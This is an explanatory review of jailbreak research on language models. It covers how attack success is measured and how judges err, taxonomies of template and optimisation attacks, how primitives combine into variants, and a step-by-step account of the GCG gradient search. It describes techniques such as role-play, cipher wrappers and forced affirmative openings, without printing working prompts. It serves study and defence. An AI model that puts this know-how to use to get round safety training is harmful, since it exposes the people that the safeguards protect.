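# Template-based and optimisation-based attacks on language models, and why newer attacks are harder to anticipate

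## Jailbreak prompts and what it means to anticipate them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Ordinary users wrote the first famous jailbreaks by hand and shared them online, including the "Do Anything Now" prompt for ChatGPT. During 2023, researchers showed that a program could also find jailbreaks by trying candidate prompts and keeping the better ones. The literature has grown quickly since. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 932 papers from 2023 to mid-2026 and counts 2,521 distinct attacks on language models, 1,350 of them jailbreaks.

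Defenders of language models have to prepare for attacks that nobody has written yet. People often claim that newer attacks are harder to anticipate than older ones, but this is difficult to check, partly because "anticipate" has several meanings and partly because the usual measure of an attack's strength is less reliable than it seems.

### Tokens, safety training and refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It usually picks with some randomness, so it can refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next.

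The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model on a huge body of text and then train it further to make it useful and safe. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company's earlier models learned to judge the prompt and then either comply fully or refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the training reward on the answer instead. The reward penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise favours helpfulness. In a paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give a reason for the change: training focused on refusals can be brittle when a prompt obscures what the user wants. A great many jailbreak prompts obscure the user's intent.

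NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". "Direct" means that the attacker is the person using the model, so the definition excludes instructions planted in a web page for the model to read later. It includes failed attempts because it depends on intent. A definition based on results would require someone to decide whether each attempt worked, which causes many problems.

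### Wrapper and payload

A bookshop might have a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A customer asks who the murderer is in *The Blue Teapot*, and the chatbot declines. The customer then pastes in a longer text about filling in a librarian's catalogue card, with the same question in one of the blanks. The question is the payload, or forbidden request, and the text around it is the wrapper. If the customer can reuse the wrapper for a different novel, it is a template.

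In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write this in symbols, with a transformation τ turning a base request P into the prompt P′ that the model receives. They separate the transformation from the jailbreaking method, the process that produces it. A method takes a practice model, a set of practice requests and a way of scoring the answers, and returns one or more transformations. Most arguments about types of attack confuse methods with transformations.

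A jailbreak prompt does not always divide clearly into wrapper and payload. A translation or a cipher changes the payload itself, and when a second language model rewrites each request from scratch, there may be no reusable wrapper.

### Attack success rate and the judge behind it

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. For n requests,

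ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ),

where Rᵢ is the model's answer, Pᵢ is the payload, and the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model with grading instructions.

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless answer that it counts as a success, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers it counts this way. A false negative is a harmful answer that it misses, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful answers it misses. The same terms apply to detectors that screen prompts, where a false positive means turning away an innocent user. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several judges with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier missed 2.6% of the harmful answers, but about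 one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models used as judges missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful answers. At those error rates, if an attack obtained 50 harmful answers, the classifier would recognise about 49 of them and the worst chat model would recognise 3.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases, the best result of the eight. A language model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were counted 4, the worst. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 merely translated the request back into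 English. The lower score may not always be the right one, however. For a story-based attack, the grading model counted 56 successes in 150 cases, while a third judge, a trained classifier, counted none. Without human labels for each answer, it is impossible to tell which was wrong. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also concludes that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

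Some automated judges have proved accurate when checked. In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer three questions about each response before it could count as a success, and the verdicts matched human labels on 94.84% of 640 responses.

The number of attempts matters as much as the judge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes a rate averaged over all attempts from one that counts a request as lost if any of N attempts succeeds. The two can lie very far apart. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

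1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ninety attempts give about a 60% chance of at least one success, even though the attack has not improved. Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of their 50 requests to Llama 2 a hundred times with no wrapper, and their grading model judged the selected answer harmful for half of the requests. The number of attempts is therefore part of the finding when the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) reports that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time with ten attempts.

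Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless use of attack success rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. They argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each measures its quantity validly. If published success rates are higher for newer attacks than for those of a year earlier, the rise could therefore reflect stronger attacks, a more lenient judge, or more allowed attempts.

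### What the attacker can see

NIST sorts attackers by what they know about a model. A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can compute how a small change to the prompt would change the probability of a given answer. A black-box attacker can do little more than send prompts and read replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between. For example, they may use a service that returns token probabilities along with the text.

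Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so everyone has white-box access to it. An attack developed on an open model sometimes works on a closed one too. Finding an attack can therefore require much more access than using it.

### Families of attack, and what their names describe

A template attack is a reusable wrapper, usually written by a person, that accepts any payload. An optimisation-based attack produces its text by repeatedly scoring candidates and keeping the better ones. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal derivatives to choose which tokens to change, while search-based attacks need only the model's outputs and get their candidates from random edits or another language model. Attacks that come from the same kind of procedure form an attack family.

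Surveys divide the ground in other ways. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimizable Suffix Is Worth A Thousand Templates*, use two categories, template-based and optimisation-based. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks, Defenses and Evaluations for LLM Conversation Safety*, treat optimisation as one way of discovering templates, so that even a string of nonsense tokens counts as a template if it works on many requests. Chu and colleagues have six categories. Three well-known methods land in different places each time:

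| Method | How it finds its text | Jiang and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Uses gradients to choose tokens for a suffix | Optimisation-based | Template-based, optimised | Feedback-based |
| AutoDAN (genetic version) | Varies and recombines hand-written prompts | Optimisation-based | Template-based, optimised | Heuristic-based |
| PAIR | A second language model revises the prompt after each score | Template-based | Prompt-to-prompt | Feedback-based |

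By the definitions above, GCG is gradient-based and PAIR is search-based. AutoDAN fits best as search-based because it needs no gradients, though Chu and colleagues list it as requiring white-box access. *SoK* (2026) divides attacks differently, into seven types, and classifies a method that spans several by its dominant mechanism.

Much of the confusion goes away if "template" and "optimised" describe how somebody made a text, not how it reads. AutoDAN is a program that writes fluent prose. A person can devise a wrapper that turns the request into a cipher, which looks like gibberish even though no search produced it. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, labelled 43 methods as natural or garbled and found a correlation of 0.57 between garbled text and a group of white-box attacks that includes GCG. Garbled text is therefore a fallible hint about an attack's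 origin. Iyer and colleagues deal with the problem by keeping separate entries for GCG as a method of discovery and for the "adversarial suffix" it produces. They also found GCG under 29 names in 376 papers, which suggests that a fair amount of apparent novelty is relabelling.

### Do the families help anyone predict?

Zhou and colleagues argue that most surveys sort attacks by how people carry them out and don't explain why they work, which limits our ability to foresee new ones. They instead sort attacks by the weakness each one exploits. Some attacks use inputs that safety training barely covered, such as rare languages. Some exploit human-like habits that the model picked up from its training text. Others draw the model's attention away from the harmful part of a long prompt, or exploit the way each token depends on those before it.

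The complaint is plausible, but the remedy has had only a weak test. Zhou and colleagues applied their scheme to a single attack, iMIST, which appeared after they had finished collecting papers. They assigned it to three of their four weaknesses, so the scheme ruled out little. They also say that their correlations anticipated its features. One of these correlations, between searching and repeated interaction, is close to true by definition. Another, a tendency to aim at closed models, was not statistically significant in their own data, and the two targets they name, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-120B, both have open weights. They also classified the attack after reading about it, which is easier than describing it beforehand.

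Iyer and colleagues roughly measure how often new kinds of attack appear by the share of newly reported attacks that extended their taxonomy. This share, which they call an apparent rate, peaked at 26.9% in the second half of 2023 and then settled at about 18%. The decline is only limited evidence against the idea that attacks are becoming more novel, because they built the taxonomy with knowledge of the same papers, and 60 of its categories are catch-alls that each cover ten or more distinct techniques. An attack can therefore fit an existing category without resembling any earlier attack.

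### Three meanings of "anticipate"

Anticipating an attack can mean predicting its wording, or at least its strategy (the persuasive or technical idea behind it). Zhou and colleagues have this sense in mind, which is the most demanding.

Anticipating jailbreaks can also mean detecting types of attack that the defence has not encountered before. Researchers test this with held-out attacks, which they exclude from the defence's training data. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports a defence tested on three attacks composed of operations it had trained on and four composed of different ones. It kept the success rate of all four unfamiliar attacks below 10%. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) goes further and describes a detector built with only harmless and plainly malicious prompts, without any real jailbreaks. Neither defence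 relies on predicting how future attacks will be worded. Studies vary a great deal in how much the held-out attacks differ from the training attacks, and therefore in what they count as "unseen".

The paper on the detector scores an attack by multiplying its success rate by the share of attacks the detector misses:

evasion rate = ASR × (1 − detection rate).

An attack that works on 40% of requests and that the detector catches 90% of the time scores 4%, which is its success rate multiplied by the rate at which it evades detection. This score equals the share of attempts that both succeed and go undetected only if the detector catches successful and failed attempts at the same rate. If it catches failed attempts more often than successful ones, the score is too low and makes the detector look better than it is.

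The remaining sense is to estimate how much damage unseen attacks could do, without knowing what they will look like. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports on universal jailbreaks, which get past safeguards across the many exchanges that a harmful project requires. Every system tested was eventually jailbroken, but for some models the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Defenders can use those figures to get some idea of how much effort the next attacker will need. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, can identify susceptible models among 82 with about 98% fewer test prompts than a full evaluation, by comparing each model's behaviour with that of models already evaluated. However, their method predicts how new models will fare, and predictions about new attacks are harder to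 justify because they assume that future attacks will resemble those already sampled. Attackers who can study a defence before choosing their method have good reason to choose one that differs from those samples.

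## How template attacks are written, combined and shared

Attackers can often make a jailbreak that defenders have not seen by changing or combining wrappers that other people have written. How much this helps them depends largely on whether a defence detects the reused parts or only the whole prompt.

### A template as a function

A template T takes a payload p and returns a prompt T(p). In the simplest case it places fixed text before and after the payload:

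T(p) = a + p + b,

where + means joining texts end to end. In the bookshop example, a and b are the two halves of the librarian's catalogue card, and p is the question. If the template also puts the payload into a cipher, T(p) = a + e(p) + b, where e is the encoding rule.

Once a template exists, an attacker can insert a new request with almost no effort. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 28 jailbreaks and could apply all of them without help from a language model. To measure how much a jailbreak worsens a model's performance, they inserted multiple-choice science questions where an attacker would put a forbidden request.

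A template outputs text, so a second template can take that text as input and return T₂(T₁(p)). The order can matter. If the customer writes the question in Morse code and then copies it onto the catalogue card, the chatbot receives an English card with one line in Morse code. If the customer fills in the card first and then encodes it, the whole card arrives in Morse code.

Any payload can be inserted into a template, but the template may not work with all of them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it obtains harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The universal jailbreaks they found by combining techniques at random tended to work in only one field.

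### Two explanations of why templates work

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two causes of successful attacks that most later work still uses. One is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing certain requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose the bookshop's customer asks for the ending of *The Blue Teapot* and adds that every reply must open with a cheerful yes. The instruction about tone is harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions. Once the reply has opened with a cheerful yes, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

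The other cause is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and write from a huge amount of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. If the bookshop trained its chatbot to refuse using only English examples, a customer could ask in Welsh about the murderer. The chatbot would understand the question but not recognise that it should refuse to answer.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third cause, lack of robustness, to this pair, along with a mixed category for attacks that draw on at least two of the three. The need for a mixed category suggests that the causes are better suited to describing the parts of an attack than to classifying whole attacks.

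Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tried to test mismatched generalisation directly. They reasoned that if safety training covers familiar techniques one at a time, a combination of them should fall outside it. They attacked OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b with three known techniques, using ten requests in each of seven categories of harm. One technique alone succeeded in one category. The best pair and all three together each succeeded in five.

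The jump from one category to five is large, but the experiment does not isolate its cause. The comparison includes a solo result for only one of the three techniques, so either of the others might have done well alone. The technique tested alone presents the request as educational material, which Shida and colleagues list as an example of competing objectives. Their success rates are also exact sevenths although they used 70 requests, so they seem to have counted whole categories. They do not explain how many of the ten requests in a category had to succeed for it to count.

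Mismatched generalisation also requires that the model can read the disguised request. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could not. A model that misreads a cipher gives a harmless answer regardless of its safety training. If a successor can read the cipher, the attack becomes possible unless safety training also covers requests written in it. This is one reason to expect unfamiliar templates as models improve.

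### Sorting templates by what they change

It is often hard to tell from a prompt which of the causes is at work. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, sorts jailbreaks by how the attacker manipulated the prompt, which is easier to observe. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) drafted a tree of mechanisms and revised it until every attack they had collected fitted in exactly one place. The final tree has four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms.

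| Family | What the attacker changes | Main division within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | The spelling or phrasing of the request, keeping its meaning | Edits for a single prompt; changes designed for reuse |
| Encoding abuse | The form in which the text reaches the model | Encodings and character tricks; wrappers and schemas, such as forms |
| Overt carriers | The instructions or role openly given to the model | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
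| Composition and ordering | The arrangement of the prompt's parts | Harmless-looking framing; assembly from fragments |

The catalogue card belongs with the wrappers and schemas. This scheme uses "template" more narrowly than the definition given earlier, which covers a reusable wrapper from any of the four families. The scheme ignores who or what produced the text, so the perturbation family includes strings that a program found by search.

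In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used the taxonomy to choose attacks and reported results for eleven of them on eight open-weight models. Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encodings, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation were between 12.0% and 14.9%. The same models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests, so several categories of attack were only slightly more effective than asking directly.

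The judge's errors make these figures hard to interpret. On human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the violating ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable ones. At those rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them were acceptable, which is more than the highest rate in the benchmark. Its false positive rate must therefore have been lower in the benchmark, so researchers cannot use the published error rates to correct the results. If the judge wrongly flags stories and filled-in forms more often than other answers, its errors account for part of the lead of role-play and wrappers.

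The taxonomy puts each attack in one category, based on its dominant mechanism. This keeps categories from overlapping and makes results comparable across releases, but it also hides combinations of techniques. When Maple, Tapwal and colleagues built the taxonomy, they left out prompts in which no single technique dominates.

### Primitives, composites and variants

The AI Security Leaderboard, run by the research organisation FAR.AI, tests combinations of attack techniques. Timm and colleagues call each distinct technique a primitive. A composite combines two or more primitives and specifies how they are arranged. A variant is a composite with every remaining detail fixed, such as the exact format of a form. Timm and colleagues run and score these variants.

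Their collection has 67 primitives. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the request and can work alone, as the catalogue card does. Another 21 are augmentations, which support the request without containing it, such as telling the chatbot that it is an experienced librarian. Seventeen are transformations, which change the form of the text, as Morse code does. The other six are follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's reply, such as a request for more detail.

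A small number of primitives produces a large number of combinations. With 12 primitives used one, two or three at a time, the number of possible sets is

C(12,1) + C(12,2) + C(12,3) = 12 + 66 + 220 = 298,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If order matters, the total rises to 12 + 132 + 1,320 = 1,464. If order does not matter but each primitive comes in five wordings, it is 60 + 1,650 + 27,500 = 29,210. For the leaderboard's collection, the 23 core strategies with every possible selection of augmentations give 23 × 2²¹, or about 48 million, before any transformation. After removing invalid combinations, Timm and colleagues put the number of variants at over 100 million.

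These totals can exaggerate the defender's difficulty, because a defence that recognises each of the 12 primitives wherever it occurs covers all 298 sets, while one that recognises them only when they appear alone covers 4%. The results from gpt-oss-20b suggest that its safety training was closer to the second case, though that experiment's weaknesses leave room for doubt.

The leaderboard gives better evidence. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 variants assembled at random and 500 designed by one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses). They tried each variant on eight requests per field, retested the successful ones on 24 more, and ran those that succeeded again on all 72.

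| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random variants were universal, compared with 77% of the expert ones. Knowing which primitives to use therefore mattered much more than having many to choose from. The expert relied on a small set of effective primitives and left out others. Some of those others made no difference or lowered the success rate, so adding techniques does not always strengthen an attack.

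The expert variants mostly exploited weaknesses that the random ones had already exposed. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five fields, the success rates of the expert and random variants had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. A defender could have used easily made random combinations to predict where a skilled attacker would do best, without predicting any of the attacker's prompts.

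The zeros are encouraging for defenders but don't rule out working variants. If none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, the true share of working variants could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 300,000 out of 100 million. The automated judge also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample labelled by people, and the test excluded attacks that adjust themselves to the target model.

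### What people write and pass on

Jailbreaks written by people seem to reuse a few ideas in many combinations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found that the most common themes in circulating jailbreaks included role-play, coded language, fictional characters and claims that ethical limits do not apply. Rarer tactics often appeared alongside these.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, observed people at work under more controlled conditions. Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. They produced 1,364 conversations, about 28 per student, with an average of 2.95 adversarial prompts in each. The researchers labelled every conversation by hand and allowed several techniques per conversation, in order to record combinations. Their scheme has seven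 families:

- impersonation and fictional scenarios
- privilege escalation, such as claiming to be an administrator
- persuasion
- cognitive overload, which buries the request in other tasks
- encoding and obfuscation
- conflicting goals
- data poisoning

They describe role-play as one of the most used approaches and the basis of several well-known groups of prompts. The conversations are better evidence of how people put attacks together than of how strong those attacks are, because the students worked against one small model and some of their nine tasks, such as provoking false statements or extracting a hidden word, were not jailbreaks in the usual sense.

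A much larger collection covers prompt injection, a related attack in which text overrides the instructions of an application built on a language model. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions and separated the reusable template from the payload where the text allowed it. The thousands of attacks they labelled usually combined several techniques drawn from only a few underlying mechanisms. They also found that attackers in one competition, who could adapt to the defences, favoured mechanisms that common test sets underrepresent. A defender who prepares with those test sets would get too little practice against these mechanisms, even though none of them is new.

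Most attempts fail. In two of the competitions in that collection, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their aim. Sharing matters because it lets anyone copy and paste one person's rare success. If people mainly share the attempts that worked, popular collections may make writing a jailbreak look easier than it is.

People also share ideas without sharing exact text. Timm and colleagues gathered their primitives from research papers, public code, social media, forums and chat servers, and invented only a few themselves. They rewrote most of what they found because they expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well.

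### Which templates are easy to catch

Attackers can conveniently reuse a template, but reuse also makes it easier to detect. The fixed text a and b stays the same however much p varies, so once a template circulates publicly, defenders can get a copy and filter for its phrasing. According to MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a security catalogue, providers update their safeguards as new jailbreak prompts appear. Maple and colleagues keep their benchmark's attacks secret partly because developers could otherwise tune models to those prompts without making the models more robust in general.

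A recognisable wrapper may even make a request less likely to succeed. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons benchmark (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe answers to the attack prompts than to the plain requests. The models may have recognised the wrappers as jailbreaks or failed to understand the transformed requests, or the judge may have misread their answers. Maple and colleagues could not tell which.

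Filters that match known phrasing fail when the phrasing changes. MLCommons (2026) notes that each mechanism can take many surface forms, and users alter shared templates over time, while language models can rewrite them automatically. A filter may also miss a new combination of techniques even if it can detect each one separately. Templates that experts keep private should be harder still to detect, since defenders have no copy to study.

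The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues studied only partly support this. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards through the bug bounty programme of Anthropic, which makes Claude, or at the British and American AI safety institutes. Nineteen used ciphers, and some combined several strategies. The researchers applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and checked whether the latest version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that screen conversations, blocked the exchange. Although the jailbreaks were complex and their creators skilled, most almost never evaded the classifiers.

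Anthropic already had all 28 jailbreaks, however, and may have improved the classifier with some of them in mind, so the test is weak evidence about expert templates that a defender has never received. The test's evasion count also includes every exchange the classifier let through, even if the answer didn't help the attacker.

Complicated templates can make a model's answers less useful. Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to reduce performance more (rank correlation 0.69). Some complex ciphers evaded the classifier on 52% to 92% of requests but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. The loss shrinks as models improve. On average, the jailbreaks reduced benchmark performance by 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could reason at length. Defenders therefore cannot rely on a complicated template making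 the answer less useful.

One jailbreak in the comparison, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, combined evasion of 92% to 100% with a loss of less than 5%. It places a short text in front of the request and leaves the request unchanged. An attacker can reuse that text like any other template, but a program rather than a person found it, by repeatedly testing candidates against the classifier. A single run produced 135 versions.

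## How gradient-based search builds an attack string

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known program for finding jailbreak text. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used it to find short strings of tokens that got safety-trained models to answer a forbidden request when added to the end of it. The string usually reads as nonsense, and the same one can work for many requests.

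### The objective

GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply in a chosen way, such as "Sure, here is how *The Blue Teapot* ends:", rather than searching directly for a harmful answer. A model that has begun this way tends to go on to answer, as it does with the instruction to open every reply with a cheerful yes.

Four symbols are enough to write the objective down:

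- q is the request, with any surrounding text that the search leaves alone.
- s = (s₁, …, sₘ) is the attack string, made of m tokens from the model's vocabulary.
- t = (t₁, …, tₖ) is the target, the chosen opening of the answer, made of k tokens.
- p(tᵢ | q, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th target token after the request, the string and the earlier target tokens.

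The search tries to find the s that minimises

loss(s) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | q, s, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁), summed from i = 1 to k.

Adding the logarithms of the token probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole opening. If the opening has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, its probability is 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. If the model were certain to produce the opening, the loss would be 0. *Claudini* (2026), a paper about AI agents that design attack algorithms, calls this the token-forcing loss and lists more than 30 methods derived from GCG.

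The target response normally repeats the request. If it were only "Sure", the search could succeed with a string that changes the subject, for example by asking for a joke. The model would agree to that, and the attacker would get no answer to the original request.

### Estimate, test, keep

GCG repeats three steps. It estimates which single-token swaps would lower the loss, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best.

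GCG estimates the effect of each token swap from the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the input. Tokens can only be replaced whole, so GCG represents each one as a list of numbers with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. It then calculates how the loss would change if each entry moved slightly. This single calculation gives an estimate for every possible swap at every position. The estimates are rough because a real swap replaces the whole token.

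GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist the swaps with the lowest estimated loss, as *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) points out. It then draws a random batch from the shortlist and runs the model on each candidate to get its exact loss. The candidate with the lowest exact loss becomes the current string, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose a tiny model knows four tokens: fig, oak, sea and tin. Someone wants it to reply "oak" and may add two tokens to the prompt. There are 16 possible strings, with these invented losses:

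| First token | Second: fig | Second: oak | Second: sea | Second: tin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fig | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| oak | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| sea | 2.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| tin | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The search starts at "fig sea", where the loss is 3.0 and the model replies "oak" about 5% of the time. Six strings differ from it by one token. Say the gradient ranks "fig tin" first, "fig oak" second and "sea sea" third. Their exact losses are 2.5, 2.1 and 2.4, so GCG keeps "fig oak", even though the gradient ranked it second. The next batch happens to include "sea oak", which has a loss of 0.4 and a success probability of 67%, and no single swap improves on it.

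A second run starts at "oak tin", moves to "oak fig" and then reaches "tin fig", with a loss of 0.5 and a success probability of 61%. To get from there to "sea oak", it would have to pass through a string with a loss of at least 2.2. GCG can move to a string with a higher loss, because it takes the best candidate in each batch even when the current string is better. Here, if it tested every swap, it would go back to "oak fig" and then return to "tin fig". The two runs had the same objective but ended with strings that share no words.

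### A known aim and an unknown text

The original experiments used strings of 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations in all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible strings is

32,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰.

Each step changes only one token, so there are far fewer strings to choose from. Any of the 20 tokens can be swapped for 31,999 others, which gives 639,980 possible strings. Zou and colleagues shortlisted 256 swaps per position, which leaves 5,120 strings, and tested a tenth of those.

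A run tries a negligible share of the possible strings and still often finds one that works, which suggests that a great many strings work. Even if only one string in 10⁸⁰ worked, there would be ten billion of them. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 distinct strings for each of 100 requests on each of four models. For each request, they varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Not all of the strings worked, and distinct strings can resemble one another, especially when they come from the same run.

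A defender could know the request, the target, the model and the algorithm and still be unable to predict the string without repeating the run with the same seed. The objective, however, has barely changed since 2023. Later methods change the wording of the target or the search procedure, but most are still designed to make the model begin its response with a chosen opening.

Attack strings aren't completely arbitrary. Zou and colleagues noticed that one of their strings contained a readable instruction to start a sentence with "Sure", which is roughly what a person would have tried. A defence may also work without relying on the exact wording, as filters that catch unnatural text do.

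### How much does the gradient help?

GCG made the open model Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful sentence 88% of the time, compared with 25% for an older method called AutoPrompt. Both methods use the gradient to propose swaps, but AutoPrompt tests swaps at only one position per step, while GCG tests them across the whole string. The comparison therefore shows the value of testing a wider range of candidates and provides little evidence about the value of the gradient itself.

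Several newer results suggest that the gradient contributes little. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG's gradient-based estimate in a different task, searching for text that activates features inside a language model. The swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly across the estimate's ranking, whereas an accurate estimate would have ranked most of them highly.

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) compared GCG with a search that proposes token swaps at random. Both methods had 250,000 evaluations and used 20-token strings. On Llama 2 7B, the random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the variation between runs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found much the same for prompt injection. Random proposals succeeded about 33% of the time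 and gradient-guided ones about 25%, though that test covered only two kinds of task on one small model.

If random proposals work as well as gradient-guided ones, the need for access to a model's internals limits these attacks less than it first appears. The random search in Nurlanov and colleagues' study has the same objective as GCG and needs only token probabilities, but many services return only text.

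### Cost and unreliable progress

Hofer and colleagues needed about 1.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor to optimise a string for one task with gradient-based search, and 21.9 hours for a string meant to work across 18 training cases. A competing method, in which a language model writes and revises the attack, took 0.6 hours for one task and 2.4 hours for the 18 cases. When the attacks were meant to work across tasks, this method succeeded 45.2% of the time on the small model Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for gradient-based search.

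The outcome also varies widely from run to run. *Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three runs of a slightly improved GCG against Llama 3 8B, with an average success rate of 31.5% and a standard deviation of 27.6 percentage points. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) optimised three strings on two Llama 2 models together, and two of the strings drew no harmful answers from either model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call current gradient-based attacks "still unreliable" because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large, unpredictable ways.

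Some of the variation comes from where the search begins. Jia, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that the starting string affects how quickly the loss falls. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) found that a better starting string alone could substantially raise GCG's success rate.

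A falling loss doesn't guarantee a jailbreak, either. The model can produce the target opening and then refuse in the next sentence, as Jia and colleagues and Nurlanov and colleagues both describe. The random search that reached 42% used the loss alone. The full method of Nurlanov and colleagues, which also checks the model's answers when choosing among the strings it has tried, reached 80%. That gain is far larger than any difference between gradient and random proposals in their tests.

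Most of GCG's descendants try to fix one of these problems. I-GCG, by Jia and colleagues, uses different target phrases, can change several tokens in one step and starts from a string that worked on another request. They report success rates of nearly 100% on four models. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces one long run with several short ones and continues only the most promising. On Llama 2 7B, this raised GCG's success rate from 43.7% to 78.7% and cut the search time from 471 minutes to 195. The time saving is puzzling because both versions take 500 steps in total. Xiao and colleagues attribute it only to how they divide the search.

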